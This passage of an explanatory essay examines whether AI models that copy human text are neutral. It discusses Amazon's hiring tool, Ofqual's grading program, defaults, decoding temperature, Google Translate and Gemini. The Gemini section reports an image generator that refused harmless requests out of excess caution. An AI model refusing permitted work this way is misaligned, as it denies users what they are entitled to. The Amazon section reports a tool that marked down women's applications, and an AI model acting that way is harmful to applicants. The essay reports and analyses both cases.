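|d_true(x, y) − d_measured(x, y)| ≤ ε

The other is "we're all equal", which means that the groups have nearly the same distribution of the underlying qualities, whatever the measurements show. Friedler and colleagues express this with the Wasserstein distance, which Santurkar and colleagues used to compare models with opinion polls:

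W(group 1, group 2) < ε

In both formulas, ε is a small number. Both assumptions can hold at once, but then the measured groups will also look alike.

A procedure that treats people with similar measurements similarly is fair if the measurements are right, and one that gives groups similar outcomes does not discriminate between them if the groups are equal. Friedler and colleagues show that each procedure can fail under the condition that makes the other work.

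The invented example stated that the men and women were equally qualified, but a real company may have little evidence of ability besides its managers' decisions. If the managers judged ability correctly, 60 of the men and 30 of the women can do the job, and selecting 45 of each turns away 15 capable men and hires 15 women who can't do it. The company's records would be the same if 45 of the men and 45 of the women were capable, but copying the managers would then hire at least 15 men who can't do the job and turn away at least 15 women who can.

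Other evidence can sometimes help. Friedler and colleagues cite research suggesting that verbal questions in the SAT, an American university admissions test, work differently for African-American candidates, which casts doubt on their scores as a measure of ability. *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions* (2025) builds on the same framework and emphasises that people in different groups can show the same aptitude in different ways. For example, an employer who judges leadership by sports captaincies may miss it in someone who ran a household at 16.

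But "we're all equal" can also mean something that evidence about ability can't refute. A university may accept that applicants from poor districts know less mathematics at 18 and still decide to treat them as equal to the rest, because they did not choose their schools. The university is then judging which advantages should count.

### Amazon and the A-levels

Amazon tried to automate the screening of job applicants. Dastin (2018), in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, a Reuters report based on five people familiar with the project, described programs, begun in 2014, that gave candidates one to five stars. According to Recruiter's *Amazon abandons AI recruiting tool as it discriminated against women* (2018), it had emerged by 2015 that the system did not rate candidates for technical jobs in a gender-neutral way. It had been trained on ten years of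 CVs, most of them from men. Goodman, in *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women*, an analysis for the American Civil Liberties Union, adds that it marked down CVs containing the word "women's" and graduates of certain women's colleges.

A shortage of women in the records does not by itself explain this. Suppose that 900 men and 100 women apply for jobs, and that managers hire one in ten of each. Marking women down would not make a model better at predicting the managers' decisions, because women had the same chance as men. But a model that looks for people who resemble past recruits will favour men, because 90 of the 100 recruits were men. According to Goodman, Amazon's tool searched for resemblance in this way. That would not show whether the company's managers had also preferred men.

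Amazon edited the tool to treat the offending terms as neutral. Privacy International's *After three years, Amazon stopped using an AI-based hiring tool* reports that the company still abandoned it by early 2017, because nobody could ensure that it would not learn other ways to discriminate. The version of the Reuters story in Arab News (2018) adds that the results were almost random. The tool was therefore a poor copy of Amazon's past hiring, and its failure is weak evidence of what a faithful copy would have done.

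A better example is the program that Ofqual, England's exam regulator, designed in 2020, when the pandemic prevented pupils from sitting their A-levels. As Wachter and colleagues describe it, the program fitted pupils' grades to their schools' past results, so earlier pupils' marks limited the grade a strong pupil at a weak school could get. This disproportionately lowered the grades of poorer and ethnic-minority pupils, even though the program worked as its designers intended. After a public outcry, the authorities raised grades to match teachers' predictions.

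Ofqual used past results to counter inflated predictions from teachers. Past results could show roughly how many top grades to expect, but not which pupils deserved them.

### The case for deferring to practice

Conservatives since Edmund Burke have argued that long-standing practices can contain knowledge that nobody can state. A nurse who recruits staff for night shifts may choose well without being able to say what she looks for. A developer who adjusts a model that copies her choices could destroy that knowledge without noticing.

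This argument is strong when people quickly learn the results of their decisions. A baker who changes a recipe finds out the same day whether the bread has risen. Hiring managers never learn how the people they rejected would have done. Wachter and colleagues make a similar point about banks, which are unlikely to lend to applicants who fail a risk assessment just to find out whether they would repay. If the managers in the invented company underrate women, they won't find out which of the women they rejected would have been good employees. But they may notice that the women they hired do better than the men, which would suggest that they had set women a higher standard.

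Another objection to correction is that it gives developers power. In *Bias, Subjectivity and Norm in Large Language Models*, a position paper for the 2024 AEQUITAS workshop on fairness, Poibeau warns that people could use the techniques for removing bias to put an ideology into a model. He compares this to the regulation of social networks, where either private companies write the rules and decide the limits of free expression, or the state writes them and people suspect censorship. He finds none of the options entirely satisfactory.

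Developers who only copy human behaviour still have power, because they choose which text to copy. Copying limits that power only if outsiders have the data and can check whether the model matches it. A developer who corrects the model, by contrast, may be judged only against a target she chose herself. Publishing the target would help, and Poibeau wants developers to disclose all their filtering methods, including those in commercial systems.

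Poibeau's main argument is that debiasing is not neutral. Calling an association a bias implies that it departs from a norm, and no norm has everyone's agreement. People in different countries, for example, see the association between gender and occupation differently, so anyone who removes such an association is acting on a point of view.

This seems right, but it doesn't make the uncorrected model neutral. A developer who leaves the association in place relies on the norm that it is fit to reproduce in that application, and people dispute that too. Poibeau himself recommends some correction. He would remove associations that cross legal or ethical limits, weaken those that only reflect opinion, and filter differently for different applications. He also quotes the reply that Bolukbasi and colleagues gave in 2016 to people who said that society needed correcting, not software. They replied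 that computer systems should at least not amplify society's biases by accident.

The norm is more controversial in some cases than in others. Most people who argue about the invented company would probably agree that equally qualified applicants should have equal chances. They are more likely to disagree about whether the men and women were equally qualified, which is a question of fact. With the doctors' pronouns, people accept the counts but disagree about what a model should do with them.

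### Testing a preference for the status quo

People often prefer an existing arrangement just because it exists. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) calls this preference status quo bias when it is irrational. The paper cites a survey of electricity customers in California, some of whom had a much more reliable supply than others. The customers chose among six combinations of reliability and price. Of those with the more reliable supply, 60.2% preferred what they already had, and 5.7% preferred the cheaper, less reliable service that the others had. Of those with the less reliable supply, 58.3% preferred to keep it, and 5.8% wanted the more reliable one.

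Bostrom and Ord's test applies to anything that can go up or down. If someone thinks raising it would make things worse, we can ask whether lowering it would make things better. If they say no, they are claiming that the present level is better than those on either side. Few possible levels can have this property, so they need to explain why the present one does. If they can't, we have reason to suspect status quo bias.

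In the invented company, the hiring rates differ by 30 percentage points. A manager who objects to narrowing the gap to 20 should be willing to say whether widening it to 40 would be an improvement. If he thinks it would not, he has to explain what is special about 30. He may answer that he and his colleagues judged every applicant correctly, so any other gap would mean hiring worse people. This is the assumption that what you see is what you get, and once he has stated it, the company can look for evidence.

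Bostrom and Ord accept that a preference for the status quo can pass their reversal test. For example, evolution has probably matched the size of the human heart to the body, so a larger or smaller heart would do harm. They rely on this explanation only where conditions have stayed the same and the process selected for something we value. For the same defence to apply to a hiring practice, it would need a similar history, in which managers who chose badly found out and changed their methods.

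An arrangement that is not the best can also be worth keeping if changing it would be too disruptive. The United States might lose more by switching to metric units than it would gain, and the same reasoning supports leaving a country's spelling alone. Another possible reason is risk. If a hospital's records show that doctors avoid combining two drugs and nobody remembers why, a developer should leave the pattern in the model until somebody finds out. Bostrom and Ord add that uncertainty alone does not justify keeping an arrangement, because a change may also turn out better than expected.

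People who want equality can pass the reversal test too. Bostrom and Ord observe that if someone has average welfare, moving them up or down makes society less equal. A person who wants equally qualified men and women to have the same chance of a job can likewise explain why a gap in either direction would be worse. An engineer whose only aim is to predict text can also explain why the probability of "he" should stay at 0.7, but that explanation doesn't help the hospital with its job advertisements.

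The test covers only consequences, so it does not address the objection that adjusting an applicant's score because of their sex is wrong whatever the result.

Bostrom and Ord also propose a stricter version, the double reversal test. In their example, a poison in the water supply is about to lower everyone's intelligence slightly, and a safe, permanent gene therapy can offset the damage. Most people would accept the therapy. Years later the poison starts to disappear, and intelligence will rise above its old level unless somebody intervenes. Hardly anyone would put more poison in the water to prevent this. Bostrom and Ord conclude that the case for the therapy was already strong before the poison appeared.

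The invented company could face a similar situation. Suppose a fault deletes some of the women's successful applications from its archive, and a model trained on the rest would select only 20 women out of 100. The engineers add a correction that brings the number back to 30. Somebody later restores the files and retrains the model, which will now select 40 women if the correction stays. A manager who trusts the old decisions will want it removed, which is consistent because he always wanted the model to match them. A manager who is content to keep the correction will find it hard to explain why he would have opposed it before the files went missing.

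## Choosing a default when a request leaves something open

Suppose someone asks a chatbot for a short story about a doctor who arrives late for work. The request doesn't mention the doctor's sex, but the chatbot will soon need a pronoun. If it has a default, that is what it will use, since a default is what a system does when nobody has specified what it should do. The model can't leave an existing arrangement alone here, because the story doesn't exist until the model writes it. This is an objection to the second premise of the argument from copying, that a model can fill such gaps at the rates found in existing text and favour nobody, since nobody has chosen anything.

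A user who wants the doctor to be a woman can say so, and a defender of copying might therefore argue that the default hardly matters. Whether that is right depends on how often people change a default.

### How strongly defaults steer people

The best-known evidence on defaults concerns organ donation. Under an opt-in system, only people who register can become donors after death, while under an opt-out system everybody is a potential donor unless they register an objection. In 2003 the behavioural scientists Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein asked 161 people online to imagine that they had just moved to a new state and to decide whether to be a donor. Participants who were given a default could change it with one click. When the default was not to be a donor, 42% agreed to be one, compared with 82% when the default was to be a donor and 79% when they had to choose without a default.

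Johnson and Goldstein also compared European countries. Under Denmark's opt-in system, about 4% of people had registered as donors, while under Austria's opt-out system, more than 99.9% had not objected. These figures count different things, since the Austrian one includes everybody who never thought about the matter. *Nudging to donate organs*, an article on donation policy, points out that the gap does not mean people in opt-out countries are more willing to donate.

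Later research has found weaker effects. In *Defaults versus framing*, Chandrashekar, Adelina and colleagues (2023) repeated the online experiment with about 1,450 Americans. They found that 62.5% agreed to donate under the opt-in default, 73.5% under the opt-out default and 69.7% with no default. The gap between the two defaults was 11 percentage points, compared with 40 in the original experiment. They also repeated an experiment on whether people would accept notices about further health surveys, and found no overall effect of the default. The wording mattered far more, with about 92% accepting when the form offered to notify them and 29% when it offered not to.

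The effect on donations themselves is more doubtful still. *Opt-out defaults do not increase organ donation rates* (Dallacker, Appelius and colleagues, 2024) studied five countries that had switched to an opt-out system. The switch did not change the long-term trend, according to *Organ donation*, the Max Planck Society's summary of the research. *Crowding-out effects of opt-out defaults* (Güntürkün, Studte and colleagues, 2025) compared six countries that switched between 2000 and 2023 with 18 that kept an opt-in system. Donations from the dead rose by 7% on average, which could be due to chance, while the number of living donors fell by 29%. The paper's surveys and experiments suggest that people under an opt-out system are more likely to think there are already enough organs. *Does changing defaults save lives?* (2019), a more favourable review, still treats presumed consent as one factor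 among many.

A default can change the donor register without changing what happens in hospitals, partly because relatives may be able to refuse. All six countries that Güntürkün and colleagues studied let families refuse, at least at first. A chatbot's default takes effect more directly. Once the chatbot has written "he", the doctor in the story is a man unless the user objects, and a user who never thought about the doctor's sex has no reason to object. However, people in the donation experiments were deciding about their own bodies, which is very different from accepting a pronoun. The experiments support the general claim that many people leave defaults in place, but they don't show how many users would change the doctor's sex.

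Johnson and Goldstein suggested that some people keep a default to save effort and that others take it as a recommendation. People who use a chatbot to learn how to write seem likely to take its defaults as recommendations. A pupil who sees "he" in every answer the chatbot gives may conclude that "he" is the proper word.

### Whether anyone can avoid setting a default

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler argued in 2003 that some default is often unavoidable. They imagined a cafeteria director who notices that the order of the dishes affects what people eat. The dishes have to be in some order, so she will influence her customers whichever order she chooses. Similarly, a state has to decide how to treat people who die without saying whether they wanted to donate their organs.

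The state can reduce the number of people who never state a choice about organ donation. *Nudging to donate organs* describes a policy of mandated choice, under which everybody has to say yes or no at some point in their lives. Thaler and Sunstein argued for a "neutral" default of this kind in 2008, according to *Putting public policy defaults to the test*. If drivers must tick one of two boxes to submit a form, the form doesn't favour either. Some people will still die before they reach the form, and others can't make up their minds. When Virginia tried mandated choice, about 24% of the first million people it asked said they were undecided, and the state still needed a rule for them.

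Thaler and Sunstein's claim is therefore true of procedures but not always of answers. A developer has to decide what the chatbot will do when a request doesn't mention the doctor's sex, but doesn't have to choose between "he" and "she". The developer could have the chatbot ask, offer several answers, choose at random or avoid the pronoun, though each of these has a drawback.

Asking the user about a missing detail works well when the user knows the answer and it matters, as with a reference letter for a real doctor. It works badly for a story about a doctor, where the request also leaves open the doctor's age, name and accent, the town and the weather. The user would have to answer a long list of questions before getting the story. To prevent this, the developer has to decide which details the chatbot should ask about, and a chatbot that asks about sex but not age treats sex as more important.

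Offering several answers works for short outputs, but few people would want to read two versions of a novel that differ only in their pronouns. Image generators can show four pictures at once, though that doesn't guarantee variety. If a program draws each doctor separately, with a 70% chance of drawing a man, about one user in four will see only men.

Choosing at random treats the two sexes alike over many requests if the odds are even. Each reader still sees only one doctor, and the developer still has to set the odds, which could be 70 to 30 instead of even. Random choice is a bad idea when one answer is better than another, as with the dose of a medicine.

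The chatbot could also avoid "he" and "she" by repeating "the doctor" or writing "they". Repetition soon becomes clumsy, and people disagree about using "they" for one person.

### How decoding changes the split

The developer might prefer to let the training text determine the choice. The model trained on the invented sentences about doctors gives "he" a probability of 0.7, so a program that samples each word in proportion to its probability writes "he" 70% of the time.

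Many programs adjust the probabilities before sampling, using a setting called the temperature, *T*. The program raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. A temperature of 1 changes nothing. A temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities, so the new probability of "he" is

0.7² / (0.7² + 0.3²) = 0.49 / 0.58 ≈ 0.84

As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of "he" approaches 1, which is the same as always choosing the most likely word. At very high temperatures, the probability is close to one half.

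The table shows the result for several rules. The last column gives the chance that the program's pronoun matches the one in a sentence picked at random from the collection.

| Rule | Share of "he" in the output | Chance of matching the writer |
|---|---|---|
| Always the likeliest word | 100% | 70% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 84% | 64% |
| Sampling (temperature 1) | 70% | 58% |
| Temperature 2 | 60% | 54% |
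| Even split | 50% | 50% |

Always writing "he" gives the best chance of guessing what a particular writer wrote, but it removes women from the output. Sampling preserves the proportions of the text but guesses right only 58% of the time. Both methods copy people, so a defender of copying has to say which one is neutral. The model's probabilities are the same in every row, so their accuracy can't show which method is neutral.

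Developers often have good reason to use a low temperature, because it makes a program less likely to pick a strange word or a wrong date. But temperature affects every word, so it is a poor tool for adjusting a doctor's pronoun. A temperature of about 4.2 would lower "he" to 55%, but it would also fill the story with unsuitable words.

Researchers measured a similar exaggeration in image recognition several years before the first popular chatbots. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, trained one program to identify what people in photographs were doing and another to list the objects around them. For each activity or object, they calculated how often the person was a woman:

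b(cooking, woman) = c(cooking, woman) / [c(cooking, woman) + c(cooking, man)]

Here *c* is the number of photographs with that combination. The score for cooking was 0.66 in the training photographs and 0.84 in the program's descriptions of new ones. Zhao and colleagues call such an increase bias amplification. The amplification averaged 0.050 for activities and 0.036 for objects, and it was larger where the training photographs were more lopsided. Fewer than half of the activities showed it.

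The table suggests how this can happen. Zhao and colleagues note that on simple tasks with unbalanced data, a program trained only for accuracy learns to always give the majority answer, because mistakes about the minority lower its accuracy only slightly. Their own programs picked the highest-scoring description of each photograph. When a face was blurred or turned away, the usual sex of cooks could determine which description scored highest.

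To reduce this amplification, Zhao and colleagues required the program's ratio of men to women for each activity to stay within 0.05 of the ratio in the training photographs. Amplification fell by about 40% for activities and 47% for objects, with almost no loss of accuracy. They call the training photographs biased too, but a program that described 66% of cooks as women, the same share as in the photographs, would meet their requirement. The correction made the program copy the photographs more closely, so somebody who objects to the 66% itself would need a different correction.

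It is harder to measure amplification in a chatbot, because outsiders rarely know the proportions in its training text.

### Candidate defaults for the doctor

Suppose the medical register shows that 55% of doctors are men. A developer has four plausible defaults for a doctor of unstated sex. She can match the 70% in the text, match the 55% in the profession, split evenly, or have the chatbot ask.

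Matching the training text makes sense when the output is meant to be a sample of how people write. A linguist who wants typical sentences about doctors should get "he" in 70% of them if the training text uses "he" that often.

Matching the proportion of men in the profession makes sense when the output is meant to represent real doctors, as in a training exercise that simulates a hospital with 200 of them. The medical register is then better evidence than the text, which is only indirect evidence. But the developer has to decide which doctors to count. If only 40% of recently qualified doctors are men, a story about a doctor's first week on the ward should perhaps make the doctor a man 40% of the time.

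An even split is easiest to defend when the aim is to give both sexes the same chance of appearing. A schoolbook publisher may want this because some of its readers are children thinking about careers. An even split slightly misrepresents the profession, and a publisher who adopts it has decided that the effect on readers matters more.

Asking the user is best when the request is about a real doctor whose sex the user knows. If the doctor is a woman and the chatbot calls her "he" in a reference letter, it makes no difference to her that the guess was statistically reasonable.

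A default that matches the text treats sentences equally, one that matches the profession treats doctors equally, and an even split treats the sexes equally. From the counts, 700 and 300 in the collection and 55 in every 100 on the register, the developer can work out what each rule will produce. She can't choose between the rules from the counts alone, because they would be the same whichever default she preferred. She also has to know what the output is for and who will be affected if it is wrong.

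Collecting more data on which default users like best can settle the question only if users' preferences should decide it. That is a sensible assumption for the size of the text on the screen, but the choice of pronoun may affect other people instead. When a hospital's staff use the chatbot to write job advertisements, for example, the default matters more to the people reading the advertisements than to the staff.

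So the second premise of the argument from copying fails when a request leaves something open. The model can reproduce the proportions in the text, but someone has to choose them over other proportions that are just as real.

### Google Translate shows both forms

Turkish uses one pronoun, "o", for "he", "she" and "it", so "o bir doktor" can mean "he is a doctor" or "she is a doctor". Google Translate used to give only the masculine form, but it used "she" in the equivalent sentence about a nurse. The company announcement *Reducing gender bias in Google Translate* (Kuczmarski, 2018) explains that the system had learned from hundreds of millions of translations on the web and gave one answer to each query. A tendency in the examples could therefore become a fixed rule, as happens when a program always chooses the most likely word.

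In December 2018, Google began to show both masculine and feminine translations for Turkish sentences, and for single English words translated into French, Italian, Portuguese or Spanish. Melvin Johnson's *Providing Gender-Specific Translations in Google Translate* (2018) describes how the Turkish version worked. A classifier trained on thousands of examples first detected whether a query left the sex open. If it did, the system requested three translations, one masculine, one feminine and one unspecified. It then checked that the masculine and feminine versions differed only in gender. If they differed in any other way, such as one using "really" and the other "actually", the system discarded the pair and showed a single default translation.

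This strict check limited how often users saw both forms. Google estimated that about 10% of Turkish queries were ambiguous and that the system caught around 60% of those. Out of 1,000 queries, about 40 would therefore be ambiguous but still receive only one form, so the system still needed a default for them.

By 2020, Google had replaced this method with a simpler one, described in *A Scalable Approach to Reducing Gender Bias in Google Translate* (Johnson, 2020). The system produced one translation, checked whether it had added a gender that the original lacked, and if so rewrote the sentence with the other gender. For Turkish, this reduced bias by 95% compared with showing one form, up from 60% under the earlier method. Google also extended the feature to translations from Finnish, Hungarian and Persian into English, and from English into Spanish.

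Google defined bias here as choosing a gender that the original does not specify. By this definition, a system that always wrote "she is a doctor" would be as biased as one that always wrote "he is a doctor". Nobody has to decide what share of doctors should be men, so the definition avoids the dispute between 70%, 55% and 50%. It suits translation because a translator's job is to convey the meaning of the original, which doesn't include the doctor's sex.

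The solution is still not entirely neutral. One form has to come first on the screen, and the 2018 version offered no non-binary form, though Kuczmarski wrote that the team was thinking about one. The solution would also be hard to use for longer texts, since a page that mentions ten people of unstated sex has 1,024 possible combinations of "he" and "she".

### Gemini's range of people

Google chose a different kind of default for the image generator it added to its Gemini chatbot in February 2024. Raghavan (2024), the senior vice president responsible, wrote in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* that the company had tuned the feature to show a range of people. He explained that Google's users live all over the world, and that someone who asks for a picture of football players probably doesn't want them all to be of one ethnicity. This reason is about serving users and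 does not depend on the ethnic mix of real football players or of the pictures the model learned from.

The feature soon produced images that angered people. According to Gizmodo's *Google says it got it wrong over its AI imagery* (2024), these included images of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and Gemini also appeared to refuse to draw white people. About three weeks after the launch, Google stopped Gemini from generating any images of people.

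Raghavan explained that the tuning had not allowed for requests that clearly should not produce a range of people, and that the model had become so cautious that it refused harmless requests. He said Google had not wanted it to refuse to show any particular group, and that a request for "a white veterinarian with a dog" should produce one.

The mistake with the soldiers was treating the request as if it left race open. Someone who asks for a German soldier of 1943 has not mentioned race, but the date and the army leave little doubt about what most such soldiers looked like. A request for a person walking a dog has no such context, so the mistake doesn't show that a range of people is a bad default there. It does show that a developer who adds a default must also specify when it doesn't apply.

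Copying has an advantage here because the frequencies a model learns depend on the context. A model that had learned from photographs of the German army would mostly have drawn white men without any special rule. But copying might also make nearly every dog walker look alike, which is what Google was trying to prevent. A developer can try to keep the historical knowledge and change the output only when a request leaves appearance open, but some requests are hard to classify. A picture of "a scientist in the 1950s" could show a typical scientist of the period or any scientist who might have been working then.

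Google was accused of taking sides despite its good intentions, and it would have been accused of the same thing if it had left the frequencies unchanged. Google Translate had an easier task, because a user who sees both forms can also see that the original didn't specify the sex. A user who sees a single picture of a soldier can't tell that the request left anything open. Both episodes involved old versions, so they don't show how current image generators and translation systems fill such gaps.

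### Which English counts as correct

Even a request for correct English can leave something open. Some people promote gender-neutral language, such as "congressperson" or "they" for one named person, and others resist it. *Do language models practice what they preach?* (Watson, Lee and colleagues, 2024) tested which side nine models come closer to when the instructions ask only for good English. The models ranged from GPT-3 to Llama 3.1, and all have since been superseded.

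They gave the models sentences with a gap, such as "Hayden left ___ computer on." An instruction before each sentence asked for language that was, for example, "correct" or "natural", or asked the model to sound conservative or progressive. They then calculated how much of the probability went to the gender-neutral word:

share = p(their) / [p(their) + p(her) + p(his)]

A model counted as leaning conservative if its share under "correct" and similar instructions was closer to its share when told to sound conservative than to its share when told to sound progressive. Suppose a model gives "their" a 10% share when told to be correct, 5% when told to sound conservative and 30% when told to sound progressive. It counts as leaning conservative, even though it uses "their" more often when told to be correct than when told to sound conservative.

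The models leaned conservative on pronouns, but the results for job titles were mixed. Watson and colleagues think this may be because words like "congressperson" are more widely accepted. The researchers also replaced the political labels with attitudes, such as wanting inclusive language or wanting to follow traditional values. The models then leaned conservative in almost all cases, for job titles as well as pronouns. This last result is weaker evidence than it seems, because an instruction to be inclusive comes close to asking for gender-neutral words. It produces a very high share of them, and ordinary "correct" English is bound to look conservative in comparison.

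The lean can arise without any political aim in the model or its makers, because writers have used "he" and "she" for named people far more often than "they", and a model that copies them will treat the common words as natural. But when a user asks for corrections, the model may change "they" to "he" and say that "they" was wrong. Watson and colleagues worry that such advice excludes non-binary people and slows the spread of the reform. Someone who opposes the reform could make a similar complaint about a model that changed every "he" to "they".

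In a second experiment, the models' choices also depended on how much the prompt drew attention to wording. The GPT and Llama models mostly used more gender-neutral words when the prompt told them they were choosing between alternatives, even if it didn't mention inclusion. The Flan-T5 models gave mixed results. A model might therefore recommend "congressperson" when a user asks for the best word, but write "congressman" when the same user then asks for a letter.

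## Reflecting a view and endorsing it

The third premise of the argument from copying is that reproducing a view is different from holding or recommending it. This is plausible for court reporters, historians and novelists, because their readers know whose words they are reading, but people who read a chatbot's answer often don't know this. A model that changes "they" to "he" and marks "they" as a mistake is also recommending a usage, not just recording how people write.

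### One sentence in four settings

Philosophers distinguish using a word from mentioning it. "Boston is in Massachusetts" uses the name of the city, while "'Boston' has six letters" only mentions it. People can likewise mention a whole sentence without committing to it, attribute it to somebody else, or assert it as true. They can also act on it without saying it.

Suppose that a model's training text often contains the sentence "Mothers of young children make unreliable employees", and that the sentence is false.

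Suppose a historian searches old newspapers for "mothers" and "unreliable", and the search tool returns a sentence calling mothers unreliable, with the name of the man who wrote it in a 1974 letter to the editor. The tool mentions the view without endorsing it. The result is faulty if the letter contains different words or has a different date, but whether mothers are unreliable doesn't affect its accuracy. Removing the sentence would make the tool worse, because the historian wants to know who wrote such things and when.

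A personnel manager asks a model to summarise a survey, and the output reports that 124 of 400 managers agreed that mothers of young children make unreliable employees. The output attributes the view to those managers, so it is true if 124 did agree, even though all of them were mistaken. It could still mislead by leaving out the managers who disagreed. A false attribution can do serious harm. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) recounts how Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after translation software turned his Facebook post, "good morning" in Arabic, into "attack them" in Hebrew.

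A shop owner asks an assistant whether to hire a woman with a two-year-old, and the answer begins with the sentence about mothers. It gives no source or figures, so the owner will read it as a claim about mothers, and that claim is false. The model produced the sentence because it was common in the training text, but that doesn't make the answer right. Context can also show that the words express someone else's view. If the owner had asked for a speech by a bigoted foreman in a play, he wouldn't take the same words as advice.

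Suppose a company uses a model to score job applications, and the model marks one down for mentioning a nursery's parents' committee. The model's output contains no claim that mothers make worse employees, but the applicant loses her interview just as she would if a manager believed it.

The model may have learned the same pattern in all four cases, but they differ in what counts as an error and who can notice it. The shop owner can see the claim and doubt it, while the rejected applicant sees only a polite letter. The third premise is true of the search tool and the summary, but doubtful for the assistant's answer. It hardly matters for the hiring decision, because the company can turn mothers away without recommending anything.

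### Accuracy and correctness

In *The Bias Dilemma*, Deery and Bailey (2022) distinguish two standards for judging an output. Descriptive accuracy is how faithfully the output represents what people say or do. Normative correctness is whether the output is as it ought to be. A recording of a boss's racist remarks is descriptively accurate if it captures his words, even though he should not have said them.

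Deery and Bailey imagine a camera called the iBlur, which blurs out anything morally objectionable. If it photographs a man robbing a shop, it blurs the robbery, and the police can't identify him. The camera has imposed normative correctness and destroyed evidence that would have helped hold the robber to account. They argue that although people expect each other to behave well, they expect a camera to show what was in front of it.

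A real camera can fall short of this ideal. Deery and Bailey discuss early Kodak colour film, whose makers matched skin tones to a picture of a white model, so darker faces came out badly. They count this as a failure of accuracy. The example also calls for caution in comparing a language model to a camera, since a device that seems only to record can have its makers' assumptions built in.

The room for correction depends on the task. Deery and Bailey consider how several kinds of software should handle the sentence "A proper wife should be as obedient as a slave". A speech-recognition program should transcribe it exactly, and a translation program should preserve its meaning. Captioning leaves more room, and a captioning program should not label a photograph of a woman kitesurfing "A disobedient wife". If someone asks a chatbot how obedient a wife should be, it should never answer with that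 sentence.

They add that the chatbot could properly reply "Aristotle says that a proper wife should be as obedient as a slave" if the user had asked about Aristotle. But by their own account, the sentence is a loose paraphrase of scattered passages in the *Oeconomica*, though websites often present it as a quotation. Attributing it to Aristotle would therefore avoid endorsing the view, but would still be a doubtful report of what he wrote.

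Deery and Bailey usually prefer controlling a system's outputs to altering the model itself, because tasks differ so much. One model may serve many applications, and a change that suits a chatbot could ruin a transcription service. They also doubt that anyone can remove the bias completely. The best-known method for early models of word associations, from Bolukbasi and colleagues in 2016, relies at several stages on people to spot biases, and those people have biases too. Gonen and Goldberg concluded in 2019 that the method mostly hid the bias.

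Deery and Bailey compare output control to orchestras having musicians audition behind a screen so that the panel can't favour men. The comparison is not quite right, because a screen limits what the panel knows rather than overriding its verdict. The equivalent for the hiring model would be to delete the nursery from the application. Controlling the output would mean changing the scores afterwards, and nobody can tell from one low score that it needs changing.

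The Sapping Attention blog post *Language is biased. What should engineers do?* (2016) considers whether engineers should correct word associations before distributing them or leave that to the people who use them. It accepts that uncorrected associations are sometimes useful, but predicts that in most cases nobody would correct them later.

The dilemma in Deery and Bailey's title arises when an output is objectionable because it is accurate. Correcting the output can hide something people need to know, but leaving it can spread the bias. They discuss image searches for "CEO". In 2018, women ran 5% of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest American companies, and Google had changed its results to show more women. Somebody campaigning against the disparity might prefer pictures that reveal it. Deery and Bailey doubt that search results were ever an accurate record, and if they weren't, there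 is no dilemma about search results. Deery and Bailey would decide other cases one at a time.

Attribution can remove some of the conflict. A search page could show a varied set of pictures and print the 5% figure beside them, which would inform the campaigner better than pictures of 19 men and one woman. Attribution doesn't work for a decision, because a company can publish its managers' opinions alongside its own policy but still has to choose whether to interview the applicant.

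### Goldberg against Bender and Gebru

Deery and Bailey wanted to clarify a dispute from the year before. Bender and colleagues had warned that language models absorb the outlook of the people who dominate the web and then spread it. They worried about slurs, but also about phrases whose bias few readers would notice. "Women doctors", for example, suggests that a doctor is normally a man, and calling a woman's complaint about sexism a "tantrum" makes her look childish.

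Goldberg agreed with much of this but accused them of taking one side of a political question without acknowledging that there was another. In his view, they wanted models to reflect their own North American, left-leaning idea of how the world should be. He thought it at least as reasonable to want a model that reflects the language in its training text.

Goldberg's best argument concerns software that detects abuse. A model trained on text without slurs can't recognise them, so it will let abusive messages through. Scholars who study a society through its writings also need a model that retains the society's prejudices, and a novelist may want a character who swears. Goldberg accepted that a model's output should leave out slurs in many uses, perhaps most. But he thought it might be better to deal with them in the larger application than in the model, and he asked who would decide which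 words to forbid.

Rudolph, Shech and Tamir, in *Bias, Machine Learning, and Conceptual Engineering*, support part of this. They propose using language models to expose the stereotypes that people attach to ordinary concepts. This would work only if the models have learned those stereotypes. They cite research by Garg and colleagues, who used word associations and American census data to trace how attitudes to women and ethnic minorities changed over about a century. Like Poibeau, they think that removing a bias requires a norm.

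Some readers replied that Goldberg had misread the paper, and that it describes risks rather than prescribing how every model must behave. The next day he added a note accepting that this reading was possible, and said he had little objection if Bender and colleagues only meant to warn users, who could then decide for themselves.

Text from the web is not a fair sample of how people use language, which is a stronger objection to Goldberg's view that a model should reflect that use. Bender and colleagues cite surveys in which women and girls made up between 8.8% and 15% of the people who write Wikipedia. They also cite research on Twitter users who received death threats and then had their own accounts suspended, while the accounts that sent the threats stayed up. Older people's blogs against ageism attract few links, so web crawlers are less likely to find them. News reports tend to ignore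 peaceful protests and cover violent ones. Filtering then removes more of what marginalised groups have written, as the history of C4 shows.

This undermines the claim that such a model reflects language in general, but Goldberg can still make the narrower claim that it reflects its training text. Deery and Bailey add that better sampling would not end the argument, because "she" would appear near "nurse" more often than "he" even in a collection of everything ever written. They call this historical bias, following Suresh and Guttag, and distinguish it from the bias that comes from leaving people out. They also note that members of minorities often adopt the majority's style when they write, so a complete collection would still under-represent how they speak among themselves.

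The two sides can both be right, because they mostly have different settings in mind. Goldberg's best examples are detecting abuse, studying old texts and writing fiction, where the output mentions a view or attributes it to a character. Bender and colleagues are most concerned about text that circulates without a named author and is left for people to interpret. A scholar's need for a model that has learned the sentence about mothers does not justify an assistant offering that sentence to a shop owner as advice.

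### Whether a model can endorse anything

Someone defending the third premise might still say that the assistant's answer endorses nothing because a model has no views, just as a parrot that has learned to say "Vote Labour" doesn't support Labour.

Bender and colleagues make a similar argument. When two people talk, each keeps track of what the other knows, believes and intends. A language model learns from text alone and has no intention to communicate, so readers supply the meaning they find in its output. They call such a model a "stochastic parrot", where "stochastic" means governed by chance. They wrote this about models trained only to predict text. Developers have since trained assistants to give answers that people rate as helpful and correct. This may or may not amount to an intention, but it does give the answers a purpose beyond continuing a text.

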